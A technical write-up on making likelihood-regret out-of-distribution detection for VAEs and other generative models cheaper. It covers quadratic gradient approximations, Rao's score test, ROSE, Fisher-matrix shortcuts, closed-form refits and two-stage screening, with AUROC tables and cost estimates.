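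Switching to the latent variant makes batching easy, but it lowers the AUROC on SVHN from 0.875 to 0.843. The difference in false alarms is larger. To catch 80% of SVHN images, the latent variant wrongly flags 27% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 18% for the encoder variant. To catch 80% of CelebA images, the two variants wrongly flag 48% and 37% of CIFAR-10 images, and for LSUN they flag 55% and 46%.

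### Estimating the gain from one gradient

Let g be the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the encoding, and let H be the curvature of the loss, meaning the matrix of second derivatives of the negative ELBO. Moving the encoding by a small amount δ changes the ELBO by about

gᵀδ − ½ δᵀHδ

This is largest when δ = H⁻¹g, which gives

regret ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g

In the worked example, the curvature is 3 (one divided by the posterior variance) and the gradient is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The formula gives ½ × 4.5² / 3 = 3.375 nats. This exactly equals the regret from a full refit because the ELBO here is a quadratic function of the mean.

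The formula is only approximate for the variance, because the ELBO is not quadratic in it. If the encoder gets the mean right but makes the variance four times too large, the true regret is 0.81 nats, while the formula, applied to the logarithm of the variance, gives 0.56. If the variance is four times too small, the true regret is 0.32 nats and the formula again gives 0.56.

The approximation is most accurate near the optimum, so it should be more accurate for ordinary inputs than for outliers. This doesn't necessarily hurt detection, since an outlier only has to score higher than ordinary inputs. Detection could fail, however, if an outlier's encoding is so far from the optimum that the ELBO is almost flat around it. The gradient is then small and the estimate is low, even though a long refit might have raised the ELBO a great deal.

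Computing H exactly could cancel out the saving in computation. An encoding with 100 means and 100 variances has a 200 × 200 curvature matrix, and each column takes at least one more gradient computation. Kim and Pavlovic describe earlier work that avoids choosing a step size by treating the decoder as locally linear, but they note that it only suits decoders made of fully connected layers. Using only the size of the gradient takes less computation but is cruder. An input with a gradient of 4.5 and a curvature of 30 has a regret of only 0.34 nats, a tenth of the regret in the worked example, but a gradient-only score would be the same for both inputs.

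### A classical test that needs no refit

Statisticians have long been able to choose between refitting a model and taking a gradient. Bergamin and colleagues describe four standard tests of whether a model with parameters θ₀ fits new data. Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the new data, θ̂ is the parameter value that maximises ℓ, and I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood depends on the parameters. The last column applies each formula to the worked example, with the ELBO in place of ℓ and H in place of I.

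| Statistic | Formula | Needs a refit? | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2(ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀)) | Yes | 6.75 |
| Wald | (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ₀) | Yes | 6.75 |
| Gradient | ∇ℓ(θ₀)ᵀ (θ̂ − θ₀) | Yes | 6.75 |
| Rao's score | ∇ℓ(θ₀)ᵀ I(θ₀)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ₀) | No | 6.75 |

All four equal twice the regret. (The likelihood ratio in this table compares two fits of one model, whereas Ren and colleagues' score compares a main model with a background model.) In general, the four agree closely only when there are enough data to keep θ̂ near θ₀. One image is far too little data for more than a million weights, so classical theory doesn't guarantee that Rao's statistic will rank images as a refit would.

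### ROSE

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, turned the gradient approach into a detector called ROSE. They imagine adding the test input to the training set and ask how much the model would then have to improve. A second-order approximation like the one above gives, for each layer,

score(x) = s(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ s(x)

where s(x) is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's weights and F is the average of s sᵀ over the training data. F is computed once, so each test input needs only one backward pass. ROSE then standardises each layer's score using its mean and spread on in-distribution data, and takes the highest.

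F⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary inputs already produce large gradients. Suppose a layer has two weights, and the average squared gradient on the training data is 100 for the first and 1 for the second. An input with gradients of 10 and 1 scores 100/100 + 1/1 = 2. An input with gradients of 1 and 10 scores 1/100 + 100/1 = 100.01, although both gradients have the same length.

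In Choi and colleagues' derivation, as in predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML), the training data remain in the objective. This probably explains why ROSE can include the decoder's weights, even though refitting the decoder ruined likelihood regret.

The full matrix F is far too large to store. For the 1.48 million encoder weights in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, it would have about 2.2 trillion entries. Choi and colleagues handle each layer separately and approximate that layer's matrix as a product of two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The last layer of that encoder has 4,096 inputs and 200 outputs, so the two smaller matrices together have 16.8 million entries, while the layer's full matrix would have 671 billion.

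On one graphics card, ROSE processed about 110 images per second and likelihood regret about 2.5. At those speeds, a million images would take about 2.5 hours with ROSE and 111 hours with likelihood regret. The next table gives the AUROC of ROSE, likelihood regret and the PNG complexity correction, all using the same VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

| Outliers | ROSE | Likelihood regret | Complexity, PNG |
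|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.907 | 0.953 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | 0.778 | 0.682 | 0.588 |
| LSUN | 0.526 | 0.513 | 0.660 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.172 |
| Constant | 0.973 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Ten sets mixed together | 0.918 | 0.913 | 0.826 |

ROSE loses some accuracy on SVHN and gains more on faces. The near-tie on the mixture is weak evidence, because seven of its ten datasets are digits, characters, clothing or synthetic images, which are mostly easy to detect. This experiment also reran likelihood regret, with less reassuring results than Floto and colleagues' rerun. Likelihood regret's AUROC on LSUN was 0.691 in the original experiments and close to chance here. On both SVHN and LSUN, its AUROC changed more between the original experiments and this one than it differs from ROSE's here.

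ROSE's accuracy also depends on the model. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.809 with a VAE of half the standard width, 0.907 at the standard width and 0.822 at four times the standard width, although Choi and colleagues describe it as highly stable across widths. With a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, ROSE reached only 0.562 on MNIST and 0.518 on KMNIST, while PNG scored 0.922 and 0.496 on the same two datasets.

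ROSE was less affected by changes in brightness than the likelihood ratio. When Choi and colleagues varied the brightness of the CelebA faces from a fifth of normal to 1.8 times normal, ROSE's AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.976. The likelihood ratio's AUROC, with a background model trained on randomly altered pixels, ranged from 0.010 to 0.870.

### Other gradient scores

Bergamin and colleagues tested Rao's statistic on three kinds of generative model. They kept only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which treats each weight separately. They then combined the statistic with a typicality test, which measures how far an input's log-likelihood is from the average.

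The two tests miss different outliers. If the in-distribution data follow a standard Gaussian and the model's only parameter is the mean, Rao's statistic for a single input is its squared length. The all-zero vector gets the lowest possible score because no change to the mean would make it more likely. Refitting the mean would miss it for the same reason. The typicality test catches it in high dimensions, where a typical draw is far from the origin.

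To combine the tests, Bergamin and colleagues convert each result to a p-value by comparing it with the results for held-out ordinary inputs. Fisher's method then adds up the logarithms:

X² = −2(log p₁ + log p₂)

If the tests are independent and the input is ordinary, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. For example, p-values of 0.05 and 0.10 give X² = 10.6 and a combined p-value of about 0.03.

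| Model | Training data | Outliers | Gradient norm | Rao's statistic | Typicality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical VAE | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.871 | 0.958 | 0.488 | 0.938 |
| Hierarchical VAE | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.807 | 0.734 | 0.868 | 0.860 |
| Glow | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.771 | 0.875 | 0.699 | 0.884 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.862 | 0.861 |

In these four rows, the combined AUROC is never more than 0.02 below that of the best single test. On CIFAR-100, it is at most 0.584 with Glow and PixelCNN++, about the same as likelihood regret gets with a VAE.

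On SVHN, the plain gradient norm did better than Rao's statistic, even though it ignores the Fisher matrix. But it failed badly when Bergamin and colleagues swapped the datasets, training on SVHN and using CIFAR-10 as the outliers. They suspect that the diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix is too crude for larger models. ROSE uses a better approximation and has a higher AUROC on SVHN, which fits that suspicion, although the result comes from a different model.

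These scores need more computing resources than "one gradient" suggests, because they require a separate gradient for each input, whereas ordinary training code adds up the gradients of a whole batch. Bergamin and colleagues looped over the inputs one at a time, and they point to a library that computes separate gradients within a batch. Storing one gradient for the CIFAR-10 encoder takes about 6 MB, a quarter of what the refit needs. A gradient with respect to the latent mean and variance has only 200 numbers and would avoid the problem.

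*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) drops most of the matrix in a different way. It uses the size of each layer's gradient as a separate feature and estimates the joint distribution of these sizes for ordinary data. An input with an unusual combination of sizes gets a high score. The method has no settings to tune, and it beat the typicality test on most of the model and dataset pairings tried.

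*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) applies a similar shortcut to classifiers. It uses a gradient to find the 5% of features that contribute most to the predicted class, sets them to zero, and estimates the new output with a first-order approximation instead of a second forward pass. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the method accepted 7.9% of outliers on average, compared with 13.9% for the best earlier method tested. The method does no refitting, so this result supports the shortcut more than it supports likelihood regret.

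### Solving the refit with a formula

Some refits have an exact solution. Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, with weights fitted by least squares. Let X hold the training features, one row per example, let f be the features of the test input, and define

h = fᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹f

Refitting the model with the test input and any label added to the training set divides its error on that label by 1 + h. For Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the pNML regret is then log(1 + h), whatever the label. An input whose features resemble the training data might have h = 0.1 and a regret of 0.10 nats, while an unfamiliar one might have h = 3 and a regret of 1.39 nats.

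The inverse matrix has to be computed only once. With 512 features, each input then takes one forward pass and about 262,000 multiplications, far less computation than full pNML requires. The formula that Bibas, Feder and Hassner derived for the last layer of a classifier reduces computation in the same way.

The drawback is that the layers below the last one stay fixed. If the network gives a dog the features of a cat, h is small and the dog is accepted as in-distribution. A full refit might have shown that the earlier layers could easily adapt to a different label.

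Likelihood regret also has a closed form if the decoder is linear and the noise is Gaussian, as in the worked example. There is no such formula for an ordinary neural decoder, and the quadratic approximation is the nearest substitute.

### Learning the refit beforehand

A network can also learn to predict the result of a refit. f-AnoGAN, a faster successor to AnoGAN, trains an encoder after the GAN is trained and uses it instead of searching for a latent code. This suits a score based on the remaining error, because the encoder learns from normal images and may encode an outlier badly, which raises the error and makes the outlier easier to detect.

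For likelihood regret, the same mistake can lower an outlier's score, which should be high. If a second, better encoder replaces the refit, the score is the difference between the two encoders' ELBOs. In the worked example, the true posterior mean is 4 and the first encoder returns 2.5. A second encoder that has also seen only ordinary inputs might return 2.7, which would give a score of 0.84 nats instead of 3.375. If it returned 2.3, the score would be −0.96 nats. The second encoder has to be accurate on outliers, but training on ordinary inputs does not ensure this.

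Kim and Pavlovic's recursive method builds a more accurate encoder by adding encoders one at a time to a weighted mixture. Each new encoder must raise the ELBO and differ from the existing mixture, which pushes it towards parts of the latent space that the others cover poorly. The weights depend on the input, and at test time the mixture takes a single forward pass. In their experiments, the mixture gave higher likelihoods on held-out data than methods that refine each encoding with gradient steps.

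That is an advantage for estimating likelihoods, but it could be a drawback for a detector. If the mixture replaced the original encoder and also handled outliers well, refitting would improve their likelihoods very little, and the score would no longer distinguish them from ordinary inputs. If the mixture improved only on ordinary inputs, their scores would fall and detection would improve. The outcome depends on how the mixture extrapolates, and Kim and Pavlovic designed it for likelihood estimation, not for detecting outliers.

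### Refitting only the doubtful inputs

The remaining option keeps the full refit but uses it rarely. A cheap score checks every input and sends the doubtful ones on. If the cheap score takes one forward evaluation, a refit takes 250, and 1% of inputs go on to the second stage, the average is

1 + 0.01 × 250 = 3.5 evaluations per input

That is about 70 times less than refitting everything. At 10,000 inputs per second and 0.3 s per refit, the second stage would need 30 devices instead of 3,000. The doubtful inputs still have to wait for the whole refit, so this doesn't help when every answer has a tight deadline.

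The time saved depends on how fast the first stage is. Floto and colleagues timed the PNG correction at about 10 ms per image and likelihood regret at about 400 ms. Using the PNG correction first and refitting only 1% of images would take about 14 ms per image on average, only 29 times faster than refitting them all. Most of the PNG correction's 10 ms probably comes from the 200-sample likelihood estimate, since Floto and colleagues' own score took 6 ms with 200 samples and 0.03 ms with one.

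An outlier that the first stage accepts never reaches the second. Suppose a million inputs include 1,000 outliers, and the first stage sends 1% of the ordinary inputs and 60% of the outliers to the second. The second stage can then find at most 600 outliers. If refitting catches 90% of those, the system finds 540 outliers and misses 460, including 400 that were never refitted.

Xiao and colleagues' false positive rates show how much the choice of first stage matters. In the next table, each threshold is set so that 80% of the outliers go on to the refit. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 photographs that are also refitted, and the average number of evaluations per photograph, counting 250 for each refit.

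| Outliers | Photographs sent on, likelihood | Average | Photographs sent on, PNG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97% | 243.5 | 5% | 13.5 |
| LSUN | 77% | 193.5 | 50% | 126 |
| CelebA | 68% | 171 | 55% | 138.5 |
| Noise | 0% | 1 | 99% | 248.5 |
| Constant | 98% | 246 | 0% | 1 |

With the plain likelihood as the first stage, screening for house numbers saves almost no computation. A stricter threshold would save more, but it would discard the inputs that likelihood regret was designed to catch. PNG works well as a first stage for house numbers, but it is also more accurate than likelihood regret on them, so the refit may add little. For scenes and faces, where refitting has a modest advantage over PNG, about half of the photographs would need a refit.

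A gradient score such as ROSE could be a better first stage, because it approximates a related quantity and may miss the same outliers as the refit. At about 9 ms per image, it would be no slower than the PNG correction in Floto and colleagues' test, though the two timings come from different experiments. Finding out how many outliers it would lose requires running ROSE and the refit on the same inputs.

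A live system could check for such losses by refitting a random sample of the inputs that the first stage accepts. Refitting one in 1,000 adds 0.25 evaluations per input. But if the first stage missed 400 outliers in a million inputs, the sample would contain 0.4 of them on average, so the check would usually find none.
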